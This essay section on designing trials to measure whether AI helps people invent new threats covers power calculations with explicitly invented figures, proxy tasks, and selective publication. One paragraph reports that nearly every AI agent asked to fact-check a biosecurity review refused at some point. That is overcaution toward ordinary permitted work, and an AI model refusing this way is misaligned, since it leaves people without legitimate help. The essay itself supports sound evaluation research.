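The figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 40% on a known task, and from 1% to 4% on a new one. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the gain (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. With p₀ and p₁ again as the success rates without and with AI, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

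n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives about 29 for the known task (7.84 × 0.33 / 0.09) and about 421 for the new task (7.84 × 0.0483 / 0.0009).

| Invented example | Known task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 10% | 1% |
| Success with AI | 40% | 4% |
| Ratio | 4 | 4 |
| Extra successes per 100 people | 30 | 3 |
| People needed per group | About 30 | About 420 |
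| Expected successes, without and with AI | 3 and 12 | 4 and 17 |

The new task needs 14 times as many people because successes are so rare. Both trials need 15 to 21 successes in total, and the 153-person laboratory trial produced only nine on its main measure. With so few successes, the formula slightly underestimates the number of people needed, and a standard correction raises the figures to about 38 and 490.

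If the researchers tried the new task with only 30 people per group, there would be a 22% chance that nobody in either group succeeded. If nobody succeeded without AI, they would need at least six successes in the AI group for a statistically significant result, and they should expect about one. They might well report that AI helps people copy but not invent, even though in this example it quadruples the success rate for both copying and inventing.

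This is a large part of why no trial has measured inventing directly, by counting working inventions made with and without AI. At the laboratory trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial of 840 novices would cost more than $10 million. Experts should succeed more often, so a trial of experts could be smaller. If AI raised their success rate from 5% to 20%, about 72 experts per group would be enough to detect the difference. But even 144 experts would be hard to recruit, and Anthropic's trials on problems without known answers were far smaller.

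Partial credit would be less useful for measuring invention than for measuring copying. Hong and colleagues could track their novices' progress step by step because the procedure was already known. On a new task, nobody knows the steps, so a person who seems halfway done may be using an approach that won't work.

Giving each person several small tasks would help more. If each person attempted ten, and the correlation between any one person's results was 0.1 (another invented figure), the trial would need about 420 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10, or 80 people per group. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 155. The tasks would have to be short, which suits puzzles and software much better than laboratory biology.

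### Does a harmless task predict a dangerous one?

Even a perfect trial of packing puzzles would not show what the result means for weapons. For known threats, researchers can compare a proxy task with the documented work it stands in for, as Hong and colleagues did. They cannot do this for a threat that nobody has invented, because it has no documented steps.

Researchers can test whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on another. If people who do well with AI on original problems in one area of biology also do well in a different area, it becomes more plausible that the ability would carry over to dangerous work. If they don't, the first task is probably too narrow a proxy. Spiesberger's results are a reason for caution, since gains on one test mostly failed to carry over even to similar ones.

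A proxy could also overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. People working on a harmless task can buy supplies openly, ask colleagues for advice and use a model that doesn't refuse to help, so they may succeed more often than an attacker would. But they may also succeed less often, because they have to solve the problem they are given, while an attacker can try many ideas and needs only one to work.

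### Publishing a result without spreading it

First Proof publishes its problems, solutions, costs, referee reports and the systems' logs, so anyone can check its conclusions. Published problems can't be reused, so each new batch needs ten more. With dangerous work, publishing the details may be harmful. OpenAI published only the overall verdict of its pandemic experts, so outsiders can't tell whether the model lacked ideas or the prompts were poor.

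Safeguards can interfere with checking even public work. When Turner asked AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity tests, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, so he checked it by hand.

Researchers could publish harmless proxies in full. For anything sensitive, they could release only the number of successes and have a second team check the details in confidence. But even that number could reveal something useful, as the news that the TEA laser worked did. An announcement that a model had designed a working new threat would help others even if it contained no technical information.

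Selective publication biases what the public learns. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao on mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In research on new weapons, developers could easily do the opposite, publishing reassuring failures and keeping successes secret. They could reduce this bias by registering each test with an independent body before running it and agreeing in advance who will learn the result, even if the public can't.
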